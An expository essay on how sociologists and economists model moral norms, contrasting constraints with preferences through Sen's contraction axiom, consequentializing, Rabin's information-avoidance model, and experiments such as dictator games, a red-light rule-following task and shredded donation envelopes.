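A sociologist who says that people hold a norm for strong reasons may seem to be endorsing it. Gabriel Abend's "Two Main Problems in the Sociology of Morality" (2008) examines the general problem and distinguishes two traditions. Followers of Weber reject moral truth and want sociology to be free of value judgements, while followers of Émile Durkheim accept moral truth and think that sociology neither can nor should be value-free. Abend himself thinks that sociologists should take no position on whether moral truths exist, but should in practice proceed as though there were none. He adds that even if factual statements presuppose value judgements, it does not follow that sociologists are really moral philosophers.

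Kalleberg thinks this kind of restraint distorts the facts. He criticises the sociologist Robert Merton for explaining the norms of science by emotion, tradition and sanctions. In Nazi Germany, some physicists were outraged when colleagues ignored research because its authors were Jewish. Kalleberg argues that the outraged physicists had compelling moral reasons, which Merton's account leaves out, and were not just reacting to a broken convention.

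A sociologist who confuses conventions with moral norms will misdescribe the physicists, but she can tell the two apart by how people regard them. The physicists thought the rule binding even though their government and many of their colleagues had abandoned it, so for them it was a moral norm. The sociologist can report this, and the reasons they gave, without adding that they were right.

Kalleberg also argues that Merton took moral positions himself, for example when he called some popular beliefs about minorities false and proposed reforms. But calling a factual belief false does not require a moral position, and Merton could also show that people praised in their own group what they condemned in another without saying which judgement was correct. His proposed reforms are a better example, because calling discrimination a problem to be solved is a value judgement. A sociologist who makes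 that judgement could still study the causes of discrimination in the same way as one who does not.

Boudon's theory can meet Abend's standard with a small change of wording. A sociologist can say that people in a certain position find the reasons for a norm strong, rather than that the reasons are strong. This is enough to explain why someone accepts a norm at a given time, but not to support Boudon's larger claim that better moral arguments tend to replace worse ones, as he thought happened with slavery. A neutral sociologist can record which arguments won and whom they persuaded, but she cannot say that they won because they were better without judging them.

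## Whether a limit can always be rewritten as a preference

When an employee hands in an honest expense claim, a Kantian may say that she had ruled out cheating, and an economist that she preferred not to cheat. Many economists would call this a dispute about words. If she never pads a claim, they can place every honest claim above every padded one in her ranking, and she then does what she prefers. Amartya Sen, who had already questioned the idea of a single ranking by distinguishing sympathy from commitment, thought that some norms do not fit into such a ranking so easily, and he used table manners to explain why.

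### The polite guest

A dinner guest wants as much cake as she can politely take, but she thinks it rude to take the biggest slice. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when the large one isn't offered.

Her choices break the contraction axiom, a basic condition in the theory of choice. It requires that someone who chooses an option from a set still choose it when other options are removed. The idea is that if the medium slice is the best of three, it is at least as good as the small one, and removing the large slice should not change that. No fixed ranking of the slices fits the guest's choices, because she first chooses medium over small and then small over medium.

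Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can judge whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices themselves, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Once we know that the guest avoids the biggest slice, her behaviour makes sense.

However, a person can break the axiom without following any norm. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his host from the extra option.

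People usually follow norms without breaking the axiom. If the employee always rules out the same actions and picks the best of the rest, removing options she did not pick does not change her choice. The axiom fails only when a norm forbids an option because of what else is available, as with the biggest slice. A researcher who looked for violations of the axiom would therefore miss most of the norms that people treat as limits.

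### Redescribing the options

The obvious reply to Sen is that "the medium slice" is too crude a description. Taking it is modest if a larger slice is left and greedy if it is the biggest on the plate. If a theorist counts these as two options, one ranking fits both choices. From best to worst, it runs:

- the medium slice, with a larger one left;
- the small slice, with a larger one left;
- the large slice, as the biggest on the plate;
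- the medium slice, as the biggest on the plate.

A utility function can also reproduce the choices. Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, and embarrassment subtracts 1.5 from the value of whichever is biggest. With all three on the plate, her utilities are 1, 2 and 1.5, so she takes the medium slice. With only the small and medium slices, they are 1 and 0.5, so she takes the small one. But this makes the norm a weight, as Heath's additive formula did. If the large slice were worth 5, its utility would be 3.5 and she would take it. To represent a guest who never takes the biggest slice, the theorist needs a ranking like the one above, in which every modest choice ranks above every greedy one.

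Redescription can go too far. If a theorist describes each option by the whole set it came from, no option ever appears in two sets, so nobody can break the contraction axiom. Even a guest who picked her slices by tossing a coin would count as consistent. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that a theorist may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restriction would allow the distinction between modest and greedy slices. But it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about, so anyone who adopts it concedes Sen's point that consistency depends on something outside the choices. A social scientist could instead find out beforehand what the guests regard as greedy, much as Krupka and Weber collected ratings of the dictators' options.

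### Preferences "as if"

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) considered preferences that depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. His example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A visitor would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she does not rush to claim it herself. She would end up in the same chair either way, so a ranking of chairs cannot explain her reluctance.

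Sen also showed that a theorist can represent a self-imposed limit by what he called "as if" preferences. If a person, like Heath's agent, removes the forbidden options before she chooses, the theorist can build a ranking that yields the same choice by putting all the permissible options above all the impermissible ones and otherwise keeping her own order. The guest's ranking is then medium, small, large when she is offered all three slices, but small, medium when the large one is missing. Each ranking correctly predicts what she takes, but the order changes with the slices on offer.

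Sen still distinguished limits from preferences because he thought their formal equivalence was not enough to understand conduct like the guest's. The "as if" ranking puts the large slice last, as though she disliked it, but she would be pleased if the host put it on her plate. A theorist who took the ranking literally would therefore make a wrong prediction when somebody else chose for her.

Bossert and Suzumura keep the norm separate from the preferences, and their theory can still be refuted by people's choices. They describe a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a set of options and one option that a person may not choose from that set. "Do not take the last apple" forbids taking an apple when there is only one, but not when there are two. A person's choices are rational, given the norm, if some ranking of the options explains what she picks from those the norm permits.

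They prove that such a ranking exists exactly when her choices meet one condition. Choosing *x* when *y* is also permitted is taken to reveal that she likes *x* at least as much as *y*. The condition is that if her choices reveal this about a permitted *x* and every permitted option in a set, then *x* must be among her choices from that set. The polite guest would break the condition if she took the medium slice when a large one was left but the small slice when an extra-large one was left. Her norm permits the small and medium slices in both cases, so it cannot explain the switch. The ranking they construct need not be transitive, and they give stricter conditions for a fully ordered one. In *Revealed Norm Obedience* (2015), the sociologist Andreas Tutić similarly looked for axioms that characterise the choices of someone who obeys a norm.

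This approach is only as good as the evidence for the norm. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on what a norm may forbid. A theorist could watch someone choose and then declare that the person's norm forbade every option they didn't take, which would make any behaviour rational given that norm. Etzioni's charge of tautology would then apply to constraints as well as to preferences.

### Turning moral theories into rankings

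Philosophers have a parallel programme called consequentialising, which aims to show that theories that seem to reject consequentialism, such as those with side constraints, give the same verdicts as some theory on which people should bring about the best outcome. James Dreier set out the method in 1993. It takes whatever features of an action the original theory treats as morally relevant and counts them among the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, that consequence ranks as worse than any other loss. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible theory.

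The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that counting broken promises as bad is not enough to rewrite a limit on breaking them as a preference. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If he only counted violations, he would have to break his promise, just as the sheriff would have to hang one man to save five. To conclude that he should keep it, consequentialisers give Abe his own ranking, in which his breaking a promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs. A bystander, who has no special responsibility for Abe's promises, may rank the outcomes the other way round.

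Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the programme has limits. He takes consequentialism to mean that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best, according to a single complete ranking of possible worlds. He proves that a theory has this form exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: what is permissible in a situation does not depend on who is choosing.
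- No moral dilemmas: every situation offers at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one situation, *y* is not right in any other situation where *x* is available.

A rule that tells Abe to look after his own promises violates agent neutrality. Brown does not accept giving each person a separate ranking as a solution. A ranking that covered everyone would have to compare Abe's keeping his promise with Bert's keeping his, but no choice depends on that comparison, because Abe never chooses whether to be Bert. Reversing the comparison would not change any verdict, so many rankings would fit equally well, and there would be no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. Brown concludes that such moral views are not consequentialist, but does not think this argument shows they are incoherent.

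That is a problem for a philosopher who wants one account of the good, but it hardly affects economists, whose utility functions have always been specific to each person. The other two conditions matter more to economists.

A theory with absolute prohibitions can produce dilemmas, in which everything a person could do is wrong. Kuran's overloaded woman, whose duties need more hours than she has, is in this position. If a theorist ranks her options, a consequentialist has to call the highest-ranked one right. The ranking may correctly predict how she spends the week, but it leaves out her belief that she wronged somebody whatever she did. Dreier answers that a moral theory with such dilemmas is not plausible. Sociologists cannot use that answer, because they have to explain the norms people hold even if those norms conflict.

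Brown illustrates a violation of dominance with a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose three acts would produce 100, 80 and 120. An act must then produce at least 96 to be right, so the act that produces 100 is right and the one that produces 80 is wrong. If the best act is replaced by one that produces 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the act that produces 80 becomes right even though the one that produces 100 is still available. The guest's choices follow the same pattern, since she passes over the small slice in one case and takes it in the other, although the medium slice is on the plate both times.

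A consequentialiser could respond as before by treating "80 when 120 was possible" as a different outcome from "80 when the most possible was 100". Brown's proof assumes that any person could face any set of worlds as a choice. He grants that restricting which choices count as genuine might be another way to consequentialise a theory, but does not pursue it.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

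S. Andrew Schroeder, who reviews the debate in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), thinks the more important question is whether anyone *should* consequentialise a theory, assuming it is possible. The answer depends on the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers do it because they find maximising compelling and want to keep it without utilitarianism's harsher verdicts. Others, including Dreier, want to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty. On their view, a theory and its matching ranking differ only in notation, like the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

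The comparison with temperature scales is hard to accept, because this kind of rewriting works in every direction. A philosopher can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. She can turn either into a religious theory by stipulating that God wills whatever it requires. If giving the same verdicts made theories identical, all of these would be one theory, although they explain differently why lying is wrong.

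Opp's warning about circularity applies in social science, because a ranking inferred from an employee's honest claims cannot also explain those claims. The ranking may still be a useful summary. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises for a similar reason, because he wants to apply decision theory to moral rules when people do not know all the facts.

To rewrite a limit as a preference, however, a theorist has to decide how much risk of breaking it the person would accept, which the limit itself may not settle. Suppose an honest claim is worth 0 to the employee, and the theorist gives a knowingly false one a value of −10. He could equally well have chosen −1,000, since she files honestly in both cases. Now suppose she could claim a taxi fare that would bring her 5 if the firm allows it, and she is 99% sure that it does. If a false claim is worth −10, claiming the fare is worth 0.99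 × 5 − 0.01 × 10 = 4.85, so she claims it. If a false claim is worth −1,000, claiming the fare is worth 4.95 − 10 = −5.05, so she leaves it out. Her conduct in clear cases does not determine which number is right.

In *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List derive a person's preferences from whichever properties of the options motivate her. If *M* is the set of those properties, she compares two options by which properties in *M* each one has. Two conditions make this more than a redescription. She must be indifferent between options that have exactly the same motivating properties. And if a further property starts to motivate her but neither option has it, her preference between them must not change. Given some technical assumptions, preferences that meet these conditions come from one fixed way of weighing combinations of properties,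 even if *M* changes from one occasion to the next.

At the dinner table, the size of a slice and the greediness of taking it both motivate the guest. When she is alone in her kitchen, only size does, so she takes the biggest slice, even though she still weighs size against greed in the same way. The model can also distinguish between two employees who pad their claims, whereas a single ranking of claims would look the same for both. One has thought about the dishonesty and gives it little weight, while the other is not thinking of it as dishonest at all.

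Dietrich and List later applied the approach to moral theories in *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017). They characterise a theory by which properties count as relevant and how they are weighed, so two theories can agree about every act and still differ. If a theory holds that Abe should care about how many promises people break, the relevant property is a feature of the outcome, but if it holds that he should care about breaking his own promise, the relevant property is a relation between him and the act.

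Minnameier (2016), in *Rationalität und Moralität*, hopes this model can give morality a definite place in economics. Economists usually infer preferences from choices. But if people also differ in the constraints they perceive, a choice no longer reveals a preference, and researchers have to measure preferences and perceived constraints independently. The model clarifies that task, but researchers still have to find out which properties motivate a person on a given occasion.

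### Dictators and where they start

Experimenters have also tested the contraction axiom with money. List found that if dictators could take up to 5 dollars from the other player as well as give up to 5, only 10% gave anything. This result need not violate the axiom. A dictator who would have given 2 dollars may now prefer to take 5, and the axiom lets people switch to a new option. It only rules out an existing option becoming more popular when new ones are added. In the lecture *Rational Choice and Moral Monotonicity*, Cox reports that the data from List's experiment and similar ones are almost completely consistent with the axiom.

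James Cox, John List and three colleagues therefore designed a more demanding test for *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* (2017), with more than 325 dictators. One group of games shows how it worked. In each of these games the dictator and the recipient shared a total of 30:

| Game | Starting amounts (dictator, recipient) | What the dictator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 23 and 7 | give up to 8 |
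| Take | 15 and 15 | take up to 8 |
| Symmetric | 15 and 15 | give or take up to 8 |

The give and take games offer the same final divisions, from 15 each to 23 and 7, so the axiom requires a dictator to choose the same division in both. The symmetric game adds more generous divisions, which should not change the choice of a dictator who would not pick them.

The dictators' choices violated the axiom. To explain them, Cox and his colleagues add to the standard model a moral reference point calculated from the rules of the game. The recipient's part is the least she could end up with, which is 7 in all three games. The dictator's part is halfway between his starting amount and what he would have left if he were as generous as possible. This is 19 in the give game (halfway between 23 and 15), 15 in the take game, and 11 in the symmetric game (halfway between 15 and 7). Their axiom of "moral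 monotonicity" replaces the contraction axiom and requires that a person should not get less when only her own part of the reference point rises. Dictators should therefore keep at least as much in the give game as in the take game. If the reference point stays the same, the new axiom is equivalent to the old one.

Comparing groups of games, Cox estimated that raising the recipient's reference amount by 1 raised what she finally received by between 0.33 and 0.67, though one of the three estimates was only weakly significant. Under the contraction axiom, this increase should have had no effect. The dictator's own reference amount mattered much less. Raising it from 11 to 19 would reduce the transfer by less than 1.

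The theory also fits the results of Krupka and Weber, whose dictators split the money equally more often when each player started with 5 dollars. Anyone can work out a reference point before the game begins, so the theory avoids the unlimited freedom to redescribe options. But the choice of a halfway point is a modelling decision, and other rules might fit just as well. The data also can't establish whether dictators were obeying a limit or weighing a moral consideration against money, because the theory predicts the same choices in either case. Cox introduces the reference points as "moral constraints" on what one person may do to another, but the title of his co-authored paper refers to moral *costs*.

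### Rabin: what people choose to learn

In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, Matthew Rabin (1995) offers a way to tell preferences from constraints: "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints." A shopper who cares how grapes taste wants accurate information about their taste. If she also has a rule against buying grapes picked by exploited workers, she may be much less eager to learn about the workers.

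In Rabin's model, a person can do something she enjoys that may harm others. Her enjoyment is worth *v*, between 0 and 1, the harm counts as 1, and she thinks the harm will happen with probability *q*. A person with a moral preference subtracts the expected harm from her enjoyment, so acting is worth *v* − *q* to her. A person with a moral rule refuses to act if *q* is above a threshold *y*, and otherwise acts and gets the full *v*.

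If the threshold equals *v*, both agents act whenever *q* is no greater than *v*, so an observer who knew their beliefs could not tell them apart by their behavior. As long as beliefs are fixed, the limit and the preference are interchangeable.

Now suppose the shoppers can find out for certain, at no cost, whether buying the grapes is harmful. Let the grapes be worth 0.4 to each shopper, the probability of exploitation be 0.3, and the rule's threshold be 0.4. A shopper who finds out has a 70% chance of learning that the grapes are harmless and buying them, and a 30% chance of buying nothing.

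| | Buys without learning | Learns first |
|---|---|---|
| Moral preference | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Moral rule | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

The shopper with the preference gains 0.18 by learning whether buying the grapes does harm, because she can avoid the harm and still buy them when they are harmless. The shopper with the rule would lose 0.12, because her rule already lets her buy the grapes and learning more could only remove that permission. She therefore chooses not to learn, and would pay a little to avoid it.

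She would sometimes want more information. If the probability of exploitation were 0.6, her rule would forbid the grapes, and she would look for evidence that might clear them. Ideally, the evidence would be just strong enough to let her buy them. Suppose a certifier approves all harmless grapes and 4 out of 9 harmful ones. He would approve the grapes two times out of three, and the probability that approved grapes were harmful would be exactly 0.4, so she could buy them. The shopper with the preference would rather have a perfect test, although it would clear the grapes only 40% of the time.

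Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, the agent with the preference is never more likely to cause harm than the agent with the matching rule. The agent with the preference may still act more often. If perfect information is expensive and weak evidence is free, she may pay for certainty and act when she learns that doing so is harmless, while the agent with the rule relies on weak evidence and is seldom allowed to act.

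The model also implies that how people receive information matters. Someone with a moral preference would already have looked at anything free and relevant, so telling her changes nothing, but someone with a moral rule may behave better if a shop prints the facts where she cannot miss them. Just making more information available to someone with a moral rule can do harm, because she will pick out whatever excuses her. Rabin also suggests getting people to think about a moral question before they know where their interests lie, which he compares to Rawls's original position.

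All this assumes that the agent either does not notice that she is avoiding information or does not mind. If her rule also makes it wrong to avoid information, she behaves just like the agent with the preference. A person who seeks out the facts may therefore have either a preference or a demanding rule. Avoiding the facts is more informative, because it counts against a simple preference for not causing harm.

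A theorist can rewrite this limit as a preference, but only by making the preference about the agent's own beliefs. Rabin's own formula does this, describing the agent with the rule as preferring to act while she believes that the risk is at most 0.4. This preference makes her worse off for knowing more, which never happens to someone who cares only about results and processes information correctly.

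### Dictators who did not want to know

In a 2007 paper on what they called "moral wiggle room", Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested whether people avoid information of this kind. In their basic game, the dictator chose either 6 dollars for himself and 1 for the recipient, or 5 dollars for each. Of the 19 dictators, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, dictators again got 6 dollars from one option and 5 from the other, but did not know what the recipient would get. A chance draw had decided whether the recipient's amounts were as before or swapped, in which case the option that paid the dictator 6 dollars would also pay the recipient 5. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 dictators, 44% did not click. In the games where the amounts had not been swapped, only 38% chose the equal split.

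A selfish dictator has no use for the information, so it is not surprising that one would choose to remain ignorant. But if 74% of people would give up a dollar so that someone else gets 4 more, then 74% should want to know whether their dollar would do this, and only about 26% should have left the button alone. The fall in fair choices matters more, because people with a stable preference for fair outcomes would have looked and then acted as they did in the basic game. The samples were small, but later studies have found the same pattern.

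Linh Vu and colleagues combined these studies in a 2023 meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about the consequences of their choices, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when experimenters told participants the consequences. Participants who chose to find out were also about 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than those the experimenters informed. This suggests that people who seek the information are largely those who already intend to act on it.

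These results count strongly against the idea that everyone who shares in the basic game wants the other person to have more. They fit Rabin's rule, but they could have other explanations, such as some participants just clicking through the screens. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that far fewer dictators stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively. Inattention may partly explain this difference, but it could also arise because openly refusing to look is a poor excuse.

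Dana, Weber and Kuang thought that many people give because the situation puts pressure on them, and look for a justification for not giving when they would rather not. Another of their experiments supports this. As Minnameier reports, dictators knew all the payoffs but had to decide before a computer cut them off, at some point within 10 seconds, and picked one of the two options at random. Nobody had needed more than 2 seconds in a trial run, and the computer never cut anyone off before 4. Even so, it cut off 24% of the dictators, some of whom had presumably waited for it. Among those who did decide, only 45% chose the equal split. A rule about what one may *choose* could explain the waiting, since it would not forbid a dictator to let the computer choose for him, but a rule about what one may *knowingly* do cannot, because these dictators knew the payoffs. Sen's visitor likewise felt free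 to enjoy the best chair as long as someone else put her in it.

Vu and her colleagues favour a self-image explanation, in which people want to think of themselves as decent and ignorance lets them be selfish while still thinking so. On this account decency is partly a means to self-respect, and no option is strictly off limits. Minnameier adds that people may have stable moral motives that give way when the situation rewards selfishness, so the evidence does not show that they are basically selfish.

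Experimenters could compare Rabin's rule with the self-image account by telling dictators the probability that the profitable option harms the recipient, and varying that probability. A dictator with a sharp threshold should avoid the facts while the stated risk is below it and want them once the risk is above it, because he can then take the money only if he learns that the option is harmless. A dictator protecting his self-image should become gradually more willing to look as the risk rises, provided that a higher known risk makes ignorance a gradually worse excuse. The experimenters would have to track individual dictators across several probabilities, since the average for a group with different sharp thresholds would also change gradually.

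## Whether people follow rules when nothing depends on it

Even a player in a dictator game who avoids learning how his choice affects the recipient knows that there is a recipient. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) examines how much people follow rules when nobody else is affected, nobody is watching and obedience costs money.

### A red light on a screen

In the main task, a participant moves a circle across a computer screen to a red traffic light and then to a finish line. She starts with 20 units of money, worth 1 dollar in total, and loses one unit every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. The instructions explain that she can move at any time and will earn the most by moving as fast as possible, but they also state a rule to wait for the green light. She acts alone and anonymously, and there is no penalty for jumping the light. Participants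 who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned.

The experiments involved 14,034 people, mostly American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk. In the basic task, 70% waited. Among participants who first answered two questions checking that they understood what waiting would cost, 58% waited. In an abstract version, with a cross and a grey area instead of a traffic light, 60% waited, so habits learned in traffic are not the main reason people wait. The figure was also 60% among students in a Nottingham laboratory, who had no reason to fear that an online platform would withhold their pay.

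The drop from 70% to 58% may reflect people who had waited only because they did not realise that waiting cost them money. It may also reflect people who knew this but had not thought about it until the questions drew their attention to it, as one would expect from Kroneberg's model. Gächter and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot distinguish between them with their data.

### What others do and think

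A person who is alone can still care about what others expect of her. Using Krupka and Weber's method, the researchers asked 99 people who had not done the task how most others would judge it. Nearly 80% said most others would judge waiting very appropriate, and 90% said most others would judge jumping the light somewhat or very inappropriate. So even a pointless rule creates the kind of expectations that Bicchieri describes.

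To find out whose behaviour depends on these expectations, the researchers asked more participants what they would do in five scenarios, in which the share of other people who wait ranged from hardly anyone to nearly everyone. For other participants, the scenarios varied the share of people who disapprove of jumping the light. About 22–23% said they would wait in every scenario, and roughly 30% said they would wait only if enough others did or disapproved of not waiting. From the lowest share to the highest, average compliance rose from 36% to 60% when the scenarios varied other people's conduct, and from 40% to 60% when they varied disapproval.

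The people who always waited come closest to following a moral norm, since they treated the rule as binding whatever others did or thought. But someone who ticked the same answer five times without thinking would give identical responses. Carelessness was probably not rare, because in the first set of these experiments between 15% and 22% of people gave answers that fit no threshold, such as waiting when few others do but not when many do. The scenarios also never varied how burdensome waiting was, so people who waited whatever others did may still have been willing to break the rule if waiting had been more burdensome.

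Watching others had a similar effect to imagining them. In another experiment, participants saw up to six other circles replaying the moves of earlier participants. When no other circles were shown, 77% of participants waited at the light. A single rule-breaker in a group reduced this by about 8 percentage points. When all six circles jumped the light, 55% still waited.

### A charity and a fine

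The last experiments gave people more conventional reasons to obey. In one version, jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Two others added a risk that people who jumped the light would lose all their earnings.

| Version | Waited | Would wait whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55% | 27% |
| Jumping cancels the donation | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% risk of punishment | 62% | 41% |
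| The same, with a 90% risk of punishment | 78% | 57% |

Before rounding, the donation added about 7 points. The weak punishment added almost nothing, and the strong one added 16 points. Suppose jumping the light leaves a participant with 16 units and waiting leaves her with 8. The weak punishment, a 10% risk of losing everything, reduces the average value of jumping to 14.4 units, still far more than 8. The strong punishment, a 90% risk, reduces it to 1.6. Someone who cared only about money would therefore jump the light under the weak punishment and wait under the strong one.

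The weak punishment also cuts the gain from jumping by a fifth, from 8 units to 6.4. That should have deterred anyone whose moral reluctance to jump was outweighed by a gain of 8 units but not by one of 6.4, and there seem to have been few such people. But with about 500 participants in each version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

Even under the strong punishment, 22% of people broke the rule. Some of them may have gambled on escaping punishment, and 6% of those who answered the scenario questions said they would break the rule whatever others did or thought.

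### Whether this is a moral norm

When following the rule protected the donation, the share of unconditional followers rose from 27% to 39%, so people were more willing to treat the rule as binding when it served a purpose. In the basic task, participants can see no purpose in the rule, and they wait because a researcher has told them that this is the rule.

Psychologists and economists usually try to prevent participants from simply doing what the researcher seems to want. Gächter and colleagues accept that their participants were doing something like this, but argue that they set out to study it, because rules are demands. That defence is good for an experiment about laws and orders, but weaker for one about moral norms. An employee who thinks it wrong to pad her expenses would still think so if her manager announced that padding was now the rule. But if the researchers had told participants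 to go on red, most of those who waited would presumably have gone. They may have a more general moral norm, such as doing what one is asked after accepting a job, but the task does not show whether they do.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not preregister the experiments. They also note that patient people waited more often, so a rule that required something other than waiting might give different figures.

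Later experiments at Bonn varied who set the rule. *The resilience of rule compliance in a polarized society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) found that 57.8% of American participants obeyed a rule set by a researcher, compared with 52.6% when a supporter of their own party set it and 52.3% when a supporter of the opposing party did. *AI versus humans as authority figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) found that 64.3% obeyed a rule attributed to ChatGPT and 63.9% obeyed one attributed to a human. Based on the first study, the researcher's own authority seems to add only about five percentage points, although researchers still passed on the rule in every version.

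### Envelopes that go to the shredder

Participants at the red light know for certain what their choices will bring about, but Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, varied the chance that a choice would have any effect. In their Zurich laboratory, most participants received 20 Swiss francs and decided how much to give to Doctors Without Borders. Each wrote the amount on paper and sealed it in an envelope. The researchers then spun a wheel to determine whether to open the envelope and carry out the decision or shred it unread. Some participants knew that the chance of opening was 15 in 16, and others knew that it was 3 in 16. If the envelope was shredded, the charity received a fixed amount, which was nothing for some participants and all 20 francs for others.

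Suppose a participant cares only about consequences. Let π be the chance that the researchers open her envelope, *d* the amount she writes down, and κ what the charity gets if they shred it. Her expected utility is

π*u*(20 − *d*, *d*) + (1 − π)*u*(20 − κ, κ),

where the first figure in each bracket is her own money and the second is the charity's. The second term does not contain *d*, because what she wrote makes no difference once the paper is in shreds. She should therefore write whatever would be best if the researchers were certain to open the envelope, and this does not depend on π. The same holds whether she is selfish, generous or concerned about her reputation with the charity. Chen and Schonger prove it without assuming that people maximise expected utility. They need only a consistent ranking of outcomes and a preference for gambles that shift probability from worse outcomes to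 better ones.

Now suppose she is a pure deontologist. She first asks what her duty is, and considers consequences only to choose among the amounts that satisfy it. If she believes she must give at least 5 francs, she rules out smaller gifts whatever π is. Her choice among the remaining amounts depends only on consequences, so by the previous argument π does not affect that choice either.

The probability matters only to someone who weighs duty against consequences. Suppose she values each franc she keeps at 1 and thinks she ought to give half. Her utility might then be

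π(20 − *d*) + 2*d* − *d*²/10,

leaving out the part she cannot influence. The duty terms, 2*d* − *d*²/10, are highest at 10 francs and count in full even if nobody ever reads the paper. But writing down one more franc costs her only π francs on average. The best amount is *d* = 10 − 5π, or about 5.30 francs when the chance of opening is 15 in 16 and 9.10 francs when it is 3 in 16.

Varying the chance that a decision will count distinguishes two of the roles a norm may play in choice. The pure deontologist treats duty as a constraint, while the mixed participant weighs it against money, as in Krupka and Weber's or Capraro and Perc's utility function. If giving rises as the decision becomes less likely to count, at least some people are weighing duty against money.

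In Chen and Schonger's laboratory experiment, participants gave an average of 25% of the money when the researchers would probably open the envelope containing their decision, and 38% when the researchers would probably shred it. The evidence is thin, however. Shredding destroyed data, so Chen and Schonger could analyse only 71 of 264 decisions, and the effect in their main regression was significant only at the 10% level.

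Chen and Schonger therefore ran a larger experiment online, in which 902 people divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. The chance that a decision would count ranged from 100% to 1%. People gave an average of 18% of the money when the chance was 100%, and 27% when it was 1%. Chen and Schonger report an increase of about 33%, because their fitted line rises by 7 points, roughly a third of the average gift. The effect was significant at the 5% level, but the probability explained less than 1% of the variation in giving. The researchers could also see every decision, including those they did not carry out, so this version did not remove the wish to look good to them.

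### Other reasons to give more

When the chance of opening the envelope fell, giving rose from 28% to 40% if the charity got nothing from a shredded envelope, and from 20% to 34% if it got all 20 francs. Chen and Schonger can therefore largely set aside the explanation that participants wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average, which predicts that giving would fall in the second case. Suppose someone wanted the charity to get 3 francs on average, and the chance of opening was 3 in 16. She would have to write down 16 francs if the charity got nothing from a shredded envelope. If it got 20 francs, it could already expect more than 16, so she could write zero.

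People may also not bother to think about a decision that will probably never count, and fall back on a rule of thumb such as sharing equally. If so, they should decide faster when the decision is unlikely to count. But participants in the laboratory took about the same time either way, and those online spent the least time when their decision was certain to count, although the researchers had timings only for the whole session.

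Self-image is harder to rule out. If the paper will probably be shredded, writing down 9 francs lets a person feel generous at little expected cost, and she can still feel generous after it is shredded. Chen and Schonger argue that this motive differs from duty, but neither experiment tests for self-image. Vu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why people avoid learning whom they harm. Someone who judged herself strictly might realize that a promise she probably won't have to keep proves little about her, but not everyone is so strict. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that people care only about money and what happens to others, but they don't establish that the remaining motive is a sense of duty.

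They also raise a problem for other experiments. To save money, researchers often ask people to make many decisions and then carry out only one, chosen at random. If lower odds make people more generous, people in such experiments will be more generous than they would be if every decision counted.

### Six conflicts between ends and means

People deciding whether to give to charity still have to choose between money for themselves and money for someone else. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, removed that trade-off from all but one of their tasks. Participants first chose between sending 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer and giving 2 euros to another participant. The researchers paid in either case, and 93% chose the charity. The researchers then changed the situation so that participants could get the better result only by doing something objectionable.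 The analysis covers 548 of the 593 people who finished, mainly because it excludes those who preferred to give the 2 euros.

| Task | What the better result required | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | paying another participant 2 euros so that he sends the charity 20 euros, instead of sending it 15 oneself | 20% |
| Trolley | taking a donation that would save one life and using it to save three others | 22% |
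| Group donation | giving an outsider 2 euros instead of making a gesture for a donation that others had already destroyed | 32% |
| Traffic lights | jumping red lights to keep more of one's own money | 37% |
| Lie | deceiving another participant, who loses 2 euros, to get the charity 15 | 39% |
| Statement | declaring anonymously that one supports the destruction of the environment, to get the charity 15 euros | 44% |

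The trolley task involved real patients. A donation of 380 euros would let a charity treat five people with tuberculosis in one Indian state, saving one life on average. Participants could move the donation to another state, where the researchers would triple it and so save three lives on average. For some participants the choice was hypothetical, and for others there was a 10% chance that the researchers would carry it out. In the hypothetical group, 21% refused to move the donation, compared with 24% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

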